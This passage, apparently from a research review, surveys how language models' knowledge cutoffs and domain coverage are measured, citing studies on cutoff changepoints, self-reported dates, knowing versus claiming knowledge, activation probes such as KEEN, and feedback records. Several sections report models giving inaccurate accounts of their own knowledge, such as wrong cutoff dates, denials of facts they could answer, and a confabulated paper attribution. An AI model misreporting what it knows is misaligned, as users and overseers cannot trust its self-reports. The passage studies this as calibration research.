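Here *p*₁ to *p_N* are the probabilities that the model gives to the *N* successive word fragments. The month with the lowest average perplexity is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

The training data of RedPajama, an open model, included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, yet the model best fits the mid-2019 versions of the articles. Cheng and colleagues found two reasons in the training text. First, much of it came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, whose new crawls still contain many old pages. A 2023 crawl includes Wikipedia text from as early as 2016. Second, the software that developers used to remove duplicate documents missed older versions of the same article and copies that differed only in spacing or citation numbers. Over 80% of the Wikipedia texts in RedPajama's training data therefore dated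 from before 2023.

Deliberate repetition can instead make models fit a later date best. The Pile, another collection of training text, contains its March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times, and models trained on it fit March 2020 best. When the repeats were removed, the best fit moved to an earlier date.

A model with an effective cutoff of 2019 can still know things about 2022, but where versions of a text differ, for example over a tax threshold, it tends to follow an old one.

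Developers' stated dates also need interpreting. Anthropic publishes both a "reliable knowledge cutoff" and a "training data cutoff" for its models, and the two can be months apart. The reliable cutoff of Claude Haiku 4.5 is February 2025, but *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives July 2025 as the end of its training data. The two cutoffs are both January 2026 in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, and Anthropic lists June 2026 for its current models. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) adds that some developers' dates may cover only the main phase of training, while user feedback collected later can contain slightly newer information.

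### Finding the point where accuracy drops

Pęzik and colleagues measured models' knowledge cutoffs with 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, about seven for each week. A typical question asks who was shot dead outside a New York City hotel on 4 December 2024. The researchers checked every question by hand and tried to keep only those that nobody could have answered before the event. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 2 for how well it matched the correct one.

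They then put each model's scores in date order and ran a changepoint algorithm, which divides the series into stretches with different averages. In its usual form, such an algorithm minimises

cost = squared distances of the scores from their stretch's average + penalty × number of splits

Suppose a model scores 2, 2, 1, 2, 0, 0, 1, 0 on eight successive questions. Without a split, the average is 1 and the squared distances from it add up to 6. A split in the middle gives averages of 1.75 and 0.25 and lowers the sum to 1.5. The algorithm reports a drop there if the penalty is below 4.5. It can also find several drops, while a simpler method would assume just one.

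| | Self-reported | Measured drops | Developer-stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Grok-4 | October or November 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 | November 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | September 2021 | September 2023 | July 2024 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 | January 2025 |

Grok-4 stated a knowledge cutoff about a year too early (the paper gives both October and November 2023), but its answers were not consistent with that date. It declined only 6.5% of the questions about events before its first drop, and its average score on them was 1.67. It declined 77% of the questions about events after the second drop. Its responses to individual questions were a much better guide to its coverage than the cutoff it stated.

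GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, gave a cutoff two years earlier than the measured date and nearly three years earlier than the developer's. It also declined fewer questions about the period after its cutoff, only 32%. Its average score was just 0.72 even before the drop, so it had little knowledge of recent news from any period, which makes the exact date of the drop less certain.

Claude Sonnet 4's average fell from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023 and to 0.05 in December 2024. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that Anthropic first trained it on data up to early 2023 and then added a more limited selection of newer text. But in their results, 11 models from nine developers drop on 19 or 26 February 2023, and nine companies are unlikely to have changed their training data at the same point. The questions may become harder from then on, or the web may contain less usable news. The early drop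 is therefore weak evidence about how Anthropic trained this model.

When models misstate their own cutoffs, they usually name a date that is too early. Of the 34 models with at least one measured drop, 19 named a date at least six months before their last drop, and only two named one at least six months after it. A user who believed these models would often look elsewhere for information that the models already had.

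The measured dates are not fully independent of models' self-reports, because developers may train a model to decline questions about events after a stated date. Such a model would score 0 on those questions even if it had learned the answers.

In *HindsightBench*, Jia (2026) measured more recent models with a different test, giving each model only a date and asking it 20 times to recall which way the market then moved. The measured cutoff is the last month for which the model named an outcome in more than a tenth of its replies. Because this measures willingness to answer, not accuracy, Jia excluded models whose answers were no better than chance.

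| | Measured | Developer-stated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | June 2025 | December 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | October 2025 | January 2026 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | September 2025 | August 2025 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2024 | February 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | May 2024 | January 2025 |

Seven of the models in the study had both a measured and a developer-stated cutoff. The measured cutoff was three to eight months earlier than the stated one for five models, the same for Llama 3.1 70B, and a month later for GPT-5.4-mini. Changing the randomness of the replies moved one model's measured cutoff by four months, so the smaller differences may not mean much. Jia did not ask the models for their own cutoffs, so it is unclear whether newer models report them more accurately than the ones Pęzik and colleagues tested.

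### Knowing a value and claiming to know it

The date a model's knowledge ends does not show what the model remembers from before then. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) built FinDendro to test both in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*. It contains 2,226 dated facts about the US economy from 1999 to 2026, covering the share prices of 50 companies, the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions, and monthly figures such as inflation.

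For each fact, a model first answers a plain multiple-choice question, such as whether inflation in June 2023 was 2.8%, 3.0%, 3.2% or 3.4%. A separate prompt lists each value twice, once with "I know this value" and once as a best guess with "I do not know this value". By choosing one of the eight options, the model both gives an answer and states whether it knows the value. Another version of the prompt asks the model to predict the value and say whether it already knows the outcome. The last version adds an instruction to answer as if it were the end of the previous month.

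A model can often be right without remembering anything. For 47% of the numerical facts, repeating the previous month's value gives the right option, so Qian and colleagues excluded these facts when they measured knowledge. The Federal Reserve left rates unchanged in 78% of months, so they gave rises, cuts and unchanged rates equal weight when averaging accuracy. A model guessing at random would get about 27% of the remaining 1,340 facts right.

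| | Right on the 1,340 facts | Claimed to know (all facts) | Right when it claimed to know | Right when it said it did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 95% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 65% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 83% | 34% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43% | 48% | 58% | 29% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37% | 69% | 40% | 30% |

GPT-5's 76% accuracy and the 38% of facts it claimed to know are not quite comparable, because the researchers excluded some facts from the accuracy score but not from the claims. Their other results imply that GPT-5 claimed to know about 45% of the 1,340 scored facts, which is still about 30 points below its accuracy.

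GPT-5 was right far more often about facts it claimed to know, partly because it claimed to know none of the facts from after its measured cutoff. Among facts from the same period, claiming to know went with accuracy 18 points higher for GPT-5 and 39 points higher for GPT-4o. The small Qwen model claimed to know most of the facts but scored not far above chance.

Qian and colleagues also estimated when a model's accuracy and claims each end. They dated the end of accuracy to the last quarter in which it stays above the midpoint between chance and the model's 2015–2020 level. They dated the end of claims to when their rate falls below half its 2015–2020 level.

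| | Accuracy ends | Claims end | Self-reported | Developer-stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Q3 2024 | Q3 2024 | October 2024 | September 2024 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Q3 2024 | Q4 2024 | July 2024 | none |
| GPT-4o | Q1 2023 | Q2 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Q2 2021 | Q1 2023 | December 2023 | December 2023 |

GPT-5 reported its knowledge cutoff almost exactly but denied knowing much of what it knew from before that date. For example, it could correctly tell a user that its knowledge extends into 2024, then wrongly deny knowing a share price from 2021.

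Llama-3.3-70B kept claiming knowledge for seven quarters after its accuracy had fallen to about chance. The gap stayed at six or seven quarters when the researchers changed the thresholds, while GPT-4o's grew from one quarter to six. But on the news questions of Pęzik and colleagues, Llama's performance last dropped in September 2023, so its knowledge did not end altogether in mid-2021. It apparently knew about events from 2022 but not the exact financial figures, and its claims of knowledge matched the period whose events it knew. A model that names a single cutoff for both events and figures will be wrong about at least one of them.

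### When is "I do not know" a fair answer?

Picking the right value from a list is easier than recalling it. Many people could pick an old friend's phone number out of four without being able to recite it, and they would be right to say they don't know it. GPT-5 said it did not know Intel's closing share price for January 2021, then chose the correct value, 55.51, from a list. The options were roughly one typical monthly change apart, so a vague memory that Intel traded in the mid-fifties could have been enough.

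Luck explains only part of GPT-5's success. Among the facts from before its measured cutoff that it said it did not know, it got 75% right. On facts from after the cutoff it got 33%, presumably by guessing from trends. If it recognised a share *k* of the earlier facts and guessed the rest equally well, then

*k* + 0.33 × (1 − *k*) = 0.75

and *k* is 0.63. GPT-5 must have had useful information about most of these facts, though it may not have been able to state the values.

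The differences between kinds of fact suggest that many of the models' denials of knowledge were fair. GPT-5 was right about share prices 59% of the time but claimed to know them 5% of the time. Models' accuracy and claims were much closer for Federal Reserve decisions, where the only possible answers are "raised, lowered or unchanged". Seeing the options helps a lot with a share price, which is hard to recall to the cent, and hardly at all with a Federal Reserve decision, so this pattern is what we would expect if models were judging whether they could recall the answer unaided. Qian and colleagues could test this directly by asking for the values without options and counting how many answers came close.

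GPT-5 may also have been using a strict standard, since it was right on 95% of the facts it claimed to know. Someone who is 75% sure of a share price can reasonably say they don't know it. But these denials can't be used to choose questions that test a model's ability to forecast. Researchers who kept only the facts GPT-5 said it did not know would conclude that it predicts past events with 75% accuracy, when its accuracy on unfamiliar months is 33%.

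### Telling a model that it is an earlier date

Researchers who test forecasts on past events often tell a model to assume an earlier date. In FinDendro, this instruction changed how often models claimed to already know the outcome but had little effect on their accuracy. GPT-5's claims fell from 39% of cases to 1%, while its accuracy went from 76% to 75%. Llama-3.3-70B's claims fell from 63% to zero with no change in accuracy, but DeepSeek-V3.2's claims rose from 37% to 46%.

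The new denials may not be false self-reports. The instruction was to answer "as you would on that date", and on 31 May 2023 nobody knew the inflation figure for June. A model therefore follows the instruction correctly when it denies knowing that figure. The unchanged accuracy is more informative because it shows that the instruction did not stop the models from using what they had learned.

Knowledge of a period can also affect answers when a model makes no claim about it. Jia gave models economic data from past months and counted their pessimistic market forecasts. Including the date with the data widened GPT-5.5's gap in pessimism between crisis months and calm ones by 22 percentage points. When Jia attached dates that were wrong by five and a half years, the pessimism tended to follow the false dates.

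### Where does a self-reported cutoff come from?

The knowledge cutoff a model reports could come from its developer's training examples, its prompt, text about earlier models, or some sense of where its own knowledge becomes sparse. Experiments have shown that training examples and prompts can determine the dates a model states. The other two explanations are mostly conjecture.

The best evidence on the effect of training examples concerns a slightly different question, whether models know the current year. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small open model gave widely varying answers to ten requests for the current year before its assistant training, and answered 2023 every time afterwards. The researchers then repeated that training on copies of the data with every year shifted by a fixed amount. In all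 eight trials, the model's answer shifted by the same amount, to within a year, so that it answered 2223 when 200 years were added.

Developers could set the cutoff a model states in the same way. Six of the models that Pęzik and colleagues tested, including all four from Meta, gave exactly their developer's cutoff date. Llama-3.3-70B gave Meta's official cutoff of December 2023, although its accuracy on both the news and the financial questions had fallen before then. The model looks more like it was repeating a date than inspecting its own knowledge, but none of these studies traced where the date came from.

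Prompts can override what a model learned in training. Paleka and colleagues asked GPT-4o when Presidents Biden and Xi met in 2023. The model gave October 2023 as its cutoff and said there was no public record of a meeting. When the prompt stated that its cutoff was November 2023, it correctly answered 15 November. The researchers caution that it may have guessed, since newspapers were already discussing a November visit in October. If it did remember the meeting, the October cutoff had kept it from using what it had learned. Prompts can also supply newer facts, as when Anthropic's prompt for one version of Claude reportedly mentioned President Trump's inauguration in January 2025, two months after that model's cutoff.

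Training on text from or about older models would explain some puzzling answers. Both GPT-OSS models gave September 2021 as their cutoff, which is the official cutoff of GPT-3.5. OpenChat 3.5, a small model from a different developer, gave the same date, although its last drop was in January 2023. The web contains many ChatGPT replies that mention September 2021, and developers often train new models on older models' output. No experiment has yet confirmed this explanation.

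A model that estimated its cutoff from how much it remembers would probably also choose too early a date, because training data contains relatively little about the last few months. When van Adrichem and colleagues asked for the latest holder of a title or host of an event, small models without assistant training named a previous one 81% of the time and the current one 4%. Thin coverage may also explain why most of the cutoffs Jia measured were earlier than the developers' dates. It can't easily explain GPT-OSS's answer, though, because that model answered questions about 2022 and early 2023 much better than questions about later periods.

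The verb tense a model predicts is a more accurate guide to when its training data ends. After "In 1960 there", a model is likely to continue with "was", and if the year is far in the future, with "will". Van Adrichem and colleagues looked for the first year in which present and future forms together became more likely than past ones. Across 13 models without assistant training, that year was on average about ten months from the end of the training data.

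Models do not seem to use this information when they state a date. A small model trained to take the year from its prompt was given 351 different years. It stated the right year 95% of the time, but its verb tenses matched the new year in only 2% of cases. Some larger models adjusted their tenses more often, though the best did so for only 53% of the years.

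## What inside a model carries information about its coverage?

A model's statement about how well it knows Danish law could draw on four kinds of information. Two come from people, through what they have written about AI models and what the developer trained the model to say about itself. The other two arise inside the model, one when it reads the name of a topic and the other when it answers questions about that topic.

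| Source | What it could reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Text about AI models | What earlier models found hard | This model's own pattern of strengths and weaknesses |
| Statements the developer trained in | Whatever the developer measured and included | Every domain the developer did not test |
| Signals when a topic is mentioned | How much this model has stored about it | Whether the model can use what it has stored |
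| Signals while answering | How firmly this model favours its answers | Confident mistakes, and questions it hasn't tried |

Text about AI models can describe difficulties that models share, but people wrote it before this model existed, and it goes out of date. A developer's statements can describe this model exactly, but they usually cover facts such as its cutoff date and rarely its accuracy on a specific subject such as Danish tenancy law. A model will also repeat a false statement as readily as a true one, as the small model did when it gave the year as 2223.

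Suppose a developer trains a finished model further on Danish statutes, using no text about the model itself. Signals from the model's own computation should change because the knowledge behind them has changed, but a report of what the model knows would stay the same if it were based on what people wrote about the model or on the developer's earlier statements.

### Predicting accuracy from a name

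Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, tested a probe called KEEN (Knowledge Estimation of Entities). Before a model has written a word, KEEN predicts how well the model will answer questions about an entity, which is anything with a name, such as a person, a film or a football club.

It relies on earlier findings about how models recall facts. As a model processes a name, it gathers many associated facts in its activations at the last fragment of that name. The probe reads those activations in four steps:

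1. Give the model the words "This document describes Napoleon" and stop there.
2. Take the activations at the last fragment of the name from three neighbouring layers, about three quarters of the way through the model.
3. Rescale each number to lie between 0 and 1 across all the names, then average the three layers. This gives one list of numbers, *z*₁ to *z_d*, for each name.
4. Multiply each number by a weight, add up the results and squeeze the total into the range from 0 to 1:

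score = σ(*θ*₁*z*₁ + *θ*₂*z*₂ + … + *θ_d z_d*), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

A total of 0 gives a score of 0.5, for example, and a total of 2 gives 0.88. To find the weights *θ*, Gottesman and Geva asked each model an average of about five questions on each of 3,472 entities and recorded the share it got right. Using 65% of the names, they chose the weights that brought the scores closest to these shares, then tested the probe on names it had not seen.

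In six models with up to 13 billion parameters, the probe's score correlated with accuracy at 0.58 to 0.68. Views of an entity's Wikipedia page, a common measure of popularity, correlated with accuracy at only 0.25 to 0.32. Five questions give only a rough measure of accuracy, so even a perfect probe would have had a correlation well below 1. The same probe also predicted how many claims in a model's short biographies were correct, with a correlation of about 0.6, although it was trained only on question answering.

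The researchers then trained LLaMA2 7B on Wikipedia paragraphs about one entity at a time, for 20 entities. Its accuracy on the entity rose by an average of 0.16, and the score from the unchanged probe rose by 0.18. This is the best evidence that KEEN detects something particular to the model. Training changed only the model, so neither the entity's popularity nor its difficulty for other models can explain the rise.

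The extra training also made the model worse at questions about other entities, but hardly changed their KEEN scores. For 85 of these entities, accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.24 while the score went from 0.46 to 0.49. When the researchers copied the activations for the name from a middle layer to a point near the end of the model, skipping most of the later layers, accuracy returned almost to its original level. The model still held the facts, but its later layers no longer retrieved them. KEEN therefore seems to track what a model has stored more closely than what it can currently say, which makes it a better guide to coverage than to accuracy, even though its creators trained it to predict accuracy.

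KEEN also gives a hint about whole domains. One version translates a model's activations into the words they make more likely. Names the model answered questions about accurately tended to promote meaningful words, such as "Senator" or "Players" in Pythia 12B, while names it was often wrong about promoted stray numbers, abbreviations and word endings. Pythia 12B's accuracy was above average for entities that strongly promoted "Senator", which suggests that it was more accurate about politicians than about most things. But the paper shows only a few examples for each word, and it doesn't test whether the words could identify a model's strong and weak subjects.

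### Recognising a name

A model can also carry a simpler signal that marks whether a name is familiar. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for this signal with a *sparse autoencoder*, which rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few *features* chosen from thousands. Researchers can often tell what a feature responds to by reading the texts that activate it.

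They asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They scored each feature by how well it separated the two groups:

separation = share of known names that activate it − share of unknown names that activate it

Some features in the middle layers separated the groups well for all four kinds of entity. One responded to unfamiliar names, including the invented player Wilson Brown, the nonexistent film "20 Angry Men" and the misspelling "Michael Joordan". It was also more active on songs released after the models' knowledge cutoff, so the same signal could help a model detect questions about periods it doesn't cover.

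These features affect what the model does. When the researchers strengthened the feature for unfamiliar names, the assistant version of Gemma 2 2B declined nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. When they removed the feature's direction from the model, it declined far less often. They had found the features in the version without assistant training, so that training had apparently connected an existing signal to declining. The effects were weaker in two larger models. The added signal was also about twice the size of the model's ordinary activations, so the experiment shows that the feature can control refusals, but not how much it does so in normal use.

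The model's answers to direct questions were much less reliable. When the researchers asked about unknown entities, with questions such as "Are you sure you know the player Wilson Brown?", Gemma 2 2B leaned towards "yes". Strengthening the features shifted these answers only slightly. The signal that distinguished familiar names from unfamiliar ones helped determine whether the model answered, but it had little influence on what the model said about its own knowledge.

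Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku contains a similar mechanism. By default, it declines questions about a person, but features for familiar names suppress this response. The mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the requested fact is not. When a user asked for a paper by a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. Suppressing the features for familiar names eventually made it decline instead.

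### Knowing one fact but not another

In *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*, Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025) found that Gemma 2 2B could recall some facts but not others for about half of 3,669 entities. They therefore trained probes to predict whether a model would recall one particular fact. The probes read the activations at the end of an unfinished sentence, such as "The director of the movie Inception is", before the model supplies a name.

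For Gemma 2 2B, the probe was right 82% of the time, compared with 51% for the baseline. But the test was fairly easy. A fact counted as known if more fragments of the right answer were among the model's 500 most likely continuations than among the least likely 30% of its vocabulary, so a right answer ranked 400th could still count. The baseline also did not use the question. Some of the probe's success may come from detecting kinds of fact that are easy for any model, such as which country a city is in.

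The signal was absent from the smallest model, Pythia 70M, but present in the larger ones, and it appeared early in the training of Pythia 1.4B. The Pythia models learned only to predict text, so nobody had to train them to represent what they could recall. But the signal depends on context. When the researchers put other facts about the same entity before the sentence, the Gemma probe's accuracy fell to 65%.

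Later work has confirmed that activations predict correctness, though most of this information is not specific to one model. Ashuach and colleagues found that, on factual questions, a model's own activations predicted its correctness slightly better than another model's activations did. This advantage emerged in the early to middle layers and grew towards the final ones, as one would expect if the model were retrieving facts stored in its own weights. The overall pattern was the same when they added a model with 32 billion parameters.

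Ashuach and colleagues also cite a study that found no difference between a model's activations when it recalls a true fact and when it recalls a learned false association. If that is right, these signals show only that the model has found something in memory, whether or not it is true. A model trained on many outdated guides to Danish tenancy law could have strong signals of knowledge and still give wrong answers.

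### Invented diaries

In *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?*, Prato, Huang and colleagues (2025) wrote the training documents themselves, so they could check a model's signals against a complete record of what it had read, a check that none of the experiments above makes. They invented between 1,000 and 64,000 people and gave each one a diary with one to eight entries. Each entry had a numbered title and up to eight short lines such as "Time: Morning". Each entry was a separate training document, so no document showed how many entries a person had written.

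The researchers trained models to memorise all the diary entries. For 90% of the people, they also trained the models on requests such as "Recall all of Tom's diary entries, in order", paired with the right answer. They used half of the remaining people to decide when to stop training and the other half for the test. An answer counted as correct only if it contained every entry, with no extra entries and no mistakes.

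This directly tests whether a model has information about the extent of its own knowledge. The number of entries was random and the people did not exist, so a model could not infer the number from general knowledge, text about AI or information about what is difficult for other models. It could succeed only by using what it had itself absorbed.

OPT-125M, with just 125 million parameters, answered 92% of the test questions perfectly after training on 32,000 diaries. The smallest version of Flan-T5 answered 13% perfectly. Each number of entries from one to eight was equally common, so a model that remembered every entry but stopped at a random point would get one in eight right, or 12.5%. Flan-T5's difficulty does seem to have been knowing when to stop, because every version of it recalled the entries almost perfectly when the researchers put all of a person's entries into one document.

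In general, small models produced a random number of entries, and larger ones increasingly produced the right number. More diaries also helped, provided the model was large enough to hold them. The smallest OPT model, with 7 million parameters, did best with 4,000 diaries and got worse with more. Flan-T5 began to improve only at 783 million parameters, and only with the two largest sets of diaries. Recalling eight entries was no harder than recalling one.

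The models may not have known the total in advance. When Prato and colleagues supplied a person's second entry, the model continued with the third and fourth, as though it had already given the first. A model could therefore succeed by moving from one entry to the next and stopping when nothing follows, without being able to say beforehand that Tom wrote five entries. The researchers did not ask for the number alone, which would have been closer to a domain self-report.

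Most of the ability also came from this special training. OPT-125M reached 82% even when it started from random parameters, without first learning ordinary English. So the result shows that a model can learn to use the extent of its own knowledge, but not that commercial models do so by default. The researchers caution that a broad topic, with far more than eight relevant documents, may be much harder.

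To identify Danish tenancy law as a weak area, a model needs information about how much of that law exists as well as how much it has absorbed. The diaries leave out the first requirement. If Tom had written twenty entries and the model had seen five, it could recall all five and stop there, yet have no information that fifteen were missing.

### What five unmarked answers reveal

The signals that arise while a model answers questions are the only ones so far to reveal a model's own pattern across whole kinds of task. For each of their eleven kinds of visual task, Kim and Moon let a model answer five questions without telling it whether it was right. They then calculated the answer probability of each reply from the probabilities *p*₁ to *p_N* of its *N* fragments:

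answer probability = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p_N*)^(1/*N*)

This is 1 divided by the perplexity of the reply. A reply whose three fragments have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 gets 0.76. Averaging over the five replies gives one figure for each kind of task, without requiring the right answers.

The researchers scored these figures with the same partial correlation as the models' predictions.

| | Partial correlation with the model's own accuracy |
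|---|---|
| Prediction stated before answering | +0.12 |
| Confidence stated right after answering | +0.13 |
| Answer probability, five questions per kind | +0.26 |
| Answer probability, all questions | +0.36 |
| Other models' answer probabilities | −0.01 |

The table shows averages over 26 open models. With five questions, the answer probability had a positive partial correlation for 23 of them, and the 95% interval for the average runs from +0.18 to +0.34. It outperformed the stated prediction in only 17 models, so the evidence that the signal exists is stronger than the evidence that it outperforms a typical model's stated prediction. Other models' probabilities on the same questions did not help, so the signal doesn't come from the questions alone. The signal also remained after controlling for reply length and for using the same questions to measure both probability and accuracy.

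The contrast is larger in two proprietary OpenAI models. Across all the questions, the partial correlation for the probabilities was +0.78 in GPT-6 Luna and +0.49 in GPT-6.1 Terra, while for the stated predictions it was −0.03 and −0.45. Single-model figures are uncertain, but in both cases the probabilities fitted the model's own pattern much better than its predictions did.

A partial correlation of 0.26 is still weak, accounting for only about 7% of the variation that other models' results leave unexplained. The answer probability was also a poor guide to which tasks were hardest overall. In the hand-off simulation described earlier, it scored 0.11 with five questions and 0.22 with all of them, compared with 0.84 for other models' average accuracy. One likely reason is that probabilities are hard to compare between different kinds of reply. A model choosing between "left" and "right" may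 give a wrong answer a high probability, while one copying a blurred sign spreads its probability over many possible spellings.

### Why a probe works for names but not for kinds of task

Kim and Moon also looked for the same information before the model had answered, and did not find it. For each of three models, they trained a probe to predict the model's accuracy on a kind of task from its activations at the end of a prompt asking how accurate it would be. On kinds of task left out of the probe's training, the partial correlations were −0.38, −0.24 and +0.22, none reliably above zero. For changes in image quality, one model's probe reached +0.44, but probes on the other two models' activations predicted that model's accuracy nearly as well.

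This seems to conflict with KEEN, which also reads activations before any answer, but the two tests differ. KEEN was trained on more than 2,000 names, whereas Kim and Moon trained their probes on only 21 to 25 kinds of task in each round. With so few examples, a probe could easily miss a real signal, as they acknowledge. Their measure is also stricter, because a partial correlation removes the difficulty that all models share, while KEEN's score includes it. Apart from the experiment with extra training, Gottesman and Geva's results don't show how well KEEN would do on the stricter measure.

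There may also be a deeper difference. When a model reads "Napoleon", it retrieves what it has stored about Napoleon, so the amount retrieved can be measured. Reading "visual mathematics" does not make it do any visual mathematics, and how well it reads a diagram depends on computations that start only when it is given one. The results of Ashuach and colleagues fit this explanation, since a model's own activations had an advantage for facts but not for mathematics.

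Danish tenancy law probably lies somewhere between the two. A model may have read the phrase "Danish tenancy law" often without reading the statutes, so a probe on the phrase alone could be misleading. It might be better to run KEEN on the names of many Danish statutes, courts and leading cases, and average the scores. Someone would have to supply a representative list, and the average would probably still understate how weak the model is in this area, since KEEN tends to score the least-known entities too high and the best-known ones too low. The method also wouldn't cover questions that involve no named entity, such as how exercise affects mental health, which Gottesman and Geva give as a case KEEN can't handle.

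### Why the information may not reach the report

A model may be unable to report what a successful probe finds in it. Researchers train the probe on hundreds or thousands of answers that they have marked right or wrong, and the model has no such marks. In its original training, the model learns to use a signal only where that helps predict the next word, which hardly ever depends on how much this particular model knows about a subject such as Danish law. Assistant training can connect the signal to one behaviour but not others. For example, Gemma 2 declined some questions about unknown people but leaned towards "yes" when asked whether it knew them.

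A question about a whole domain may also fail to produce the signals, because it contains no particular statute to recognise or problem to solve. A model that reasons before replying could in principle try some sample questions and combine the results, but one that replies immediately has little opportunity to do so.

That cannot be the whole explanation, because models' stated confidence leaves out information even when they have just produced the relevant signal. Kim and Moon asked for confidence immediately after each answer, and the stated confidence reflected the model's own pattern about half as well as the answer probability did. The open models apparently have no good way to convert the signal into a stated number, even immediately after producing it.

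A model can learn a plausible description of itself from text about AI and its developer's statements, without any access to its own knowledge, and ordinary training does little to favor a more accurate one. This is a conjecture, but one could test it by giving a model extra training on Danish statutes, as in the example at the start, and asking it before and after about Danish law and how well it knows the subject. If its accuracy and KEEN scores rose but its description of itself stayed the same, the description would not be coming from what the model knows.

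## Can a record of past results teach a model its weak areas, and does it act on them?

A user can put a model's past results into the prompt. For example, a law firm could save a model's answers on Danish tenancy law, note which ones a lawyer corrected, and show the model this record before asking how well it knows the subject. The model would then only need to read the record correctly and act on it, without having to sense how much it knows.

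### Copying a score and working one out

Yin and colleagues gave each of 18 models its measured accuracy in every subject and asked it to report those figures. All 18 copied them without error. The models can therefore write down a profile by subject, so when they describe their weak subjects badly, the cause is something else.

Users rarely have such figures, and a deployed model mostly gets people's reactions. Yin and colleagues simulated these reactions by having a language model with the answer key play the user. Each simulated user was an expert in three of the 20 subjects, where it was told to confirm right answers and correct wrong ones. In the other 17, it accepted right answers and either accepted wrong ones or sounded unsure. After 50 questions, the tested model read a shortened history of questions and reactions and estimated its accuracy in each subject.

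Reading the history usually made the estimates worse. For 15 of the 18 models, the CBF score (1 minus the average error) was lower with the history than without it. GLM-5 dropped from 0.90 to 0.57. Answering 50% for every subject would have scored 0.54, so GLM-5 probably defaulted to about 50% wherever the user had given no clear verdict.

A second experiment replaced the vague language with right or wrong labels. Three models received labels for 398 of their answers, about 20 per subject, and again estimated their accuracy by subject. In one version, 30% of the labels were flipped at random.

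| CBF | Model, correct labels | Model, 30% flipped | Simple counting, 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.989 | 0.715 | 0.718 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.995 | 0.760 | 0.783 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.835 | 0.886 | 0.874 |

With correct labels, the two large models added up their results almost perfectly. Qwen2.5 7B did not, and its profile was further from the truth than a single overall average applied to every subject would have been (0.867).

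GPT-5.5's drop to 0.715 looks like a failure of self-assessment, but counting the same labels gives practically the same score. The labels themselves were misleading. If a share *e* of them is flipped at random, a subject with accuracy *a* appears to have

apparent accuracy = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e* = *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*a*

When 30% of the labels are flipped, a subject with 95% accuracy appears to have 68%, and one with 75% appears to have 60%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 8, which is too small to detect reliably with 20 labels per subject. A model that knew the error rate could correct for it and recover the right level, but GPT-5.5 seems to have treated the labels as correct. One statistical method that also estimates how reliable the labels are reached 0.796. It starts by assuming that about 73% of labels are right, which happens to be close to the true 70%. With correct labels,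 it did worse than counting.

### Why one overall average wins when feedback is sparse

Yin and colleagues also had simple programs estimate accuracy from the simulated users' reactions. For 14 of the 18 models, giving every subject the same overall average beat four methods that estimated each subject separately, largely because there was so little feedback. The software found a clear verdict in only 5–16% of the reactions, mostly in the user's three expert subjects. A session of 50 questions therefore produced no more than about eight verdicts, and most subjects got none. The subject-by-subject methods left their accuracy estimates for those subjects at 50%.

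Suppose a model gets 90% right in all 20 subjects, and the user reacts clearly to eight answers in three of them, approving seven. A method that works subject by subject leaves 17 subjects at 50%, which is 40 points too low. Its average error is at least 34 points, even if it is exactly right about the other three. The overall average was calculated in a way that pulls small samples slightly towards 50%:

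(approvals + 1) / (clear reactions + 2) = 8/10 = 80%

This is 10 points too low in every subject, so it wins easily, without identifying a single weak subject.

The size of the advantage depends on how far a model's accuracy is from 50%. The overall average did worse for four models, which were Qwen-Max and the three small, older ones whose accuracy is near 50% anyway. For Qwen-Max, the software missed phrases such as "that was accurate", so only 50% of the answers with a clear verdict were right, compared with 79% of all its answers. When the researchers improved the software, the overall average did better for 11 models instead of 14. A more sensible method would start every subject at the overall average and adjust it as verdicts on that subject came in, but no method in this comparison did this.

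Missing feedback did more harm than wrong feedback. When the researchers combined all of a model's sessions, correcting the existing labels raised the average score for simple counting from 0.85 to 0.89. Labelling every answer raised it to 1, but only by definition, because the target comes from the same answers. The law firm would probably learn more by having lawyers mark a few answers in every area of law than by double-checking the marks it already has in tenancy law.

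A record is useful only if it predicts future results. Yin and colleagues took the first four answers that six small Qwen models with tool access gave in each subject, and used them to predict each model's accuracy on the next four. The overall average had the smallest error for three models, and a subject-by-subject estimate had the smallest error for the other three. With only four questions, luck alone typically shifts a subject's score by more than 20 points, so this test could not have shown much about which estimate predicts best.

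### What fifteen marked answers add

Kim and Moon gave models a cleaner record. They again asked 26 open models to predict their accuracy on each kind of visual task, but this time showed each model 2, 5 or 15 of its own earlier answers to questions of that kind. Each entry contained the text of the question, the model's answer and whether it was right. The table shows the average error of the predictions in percentage points.

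| Answers in the record | Marked right or wrong | Unmarked | Only the number right | Hit rate used as the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0 | | | |
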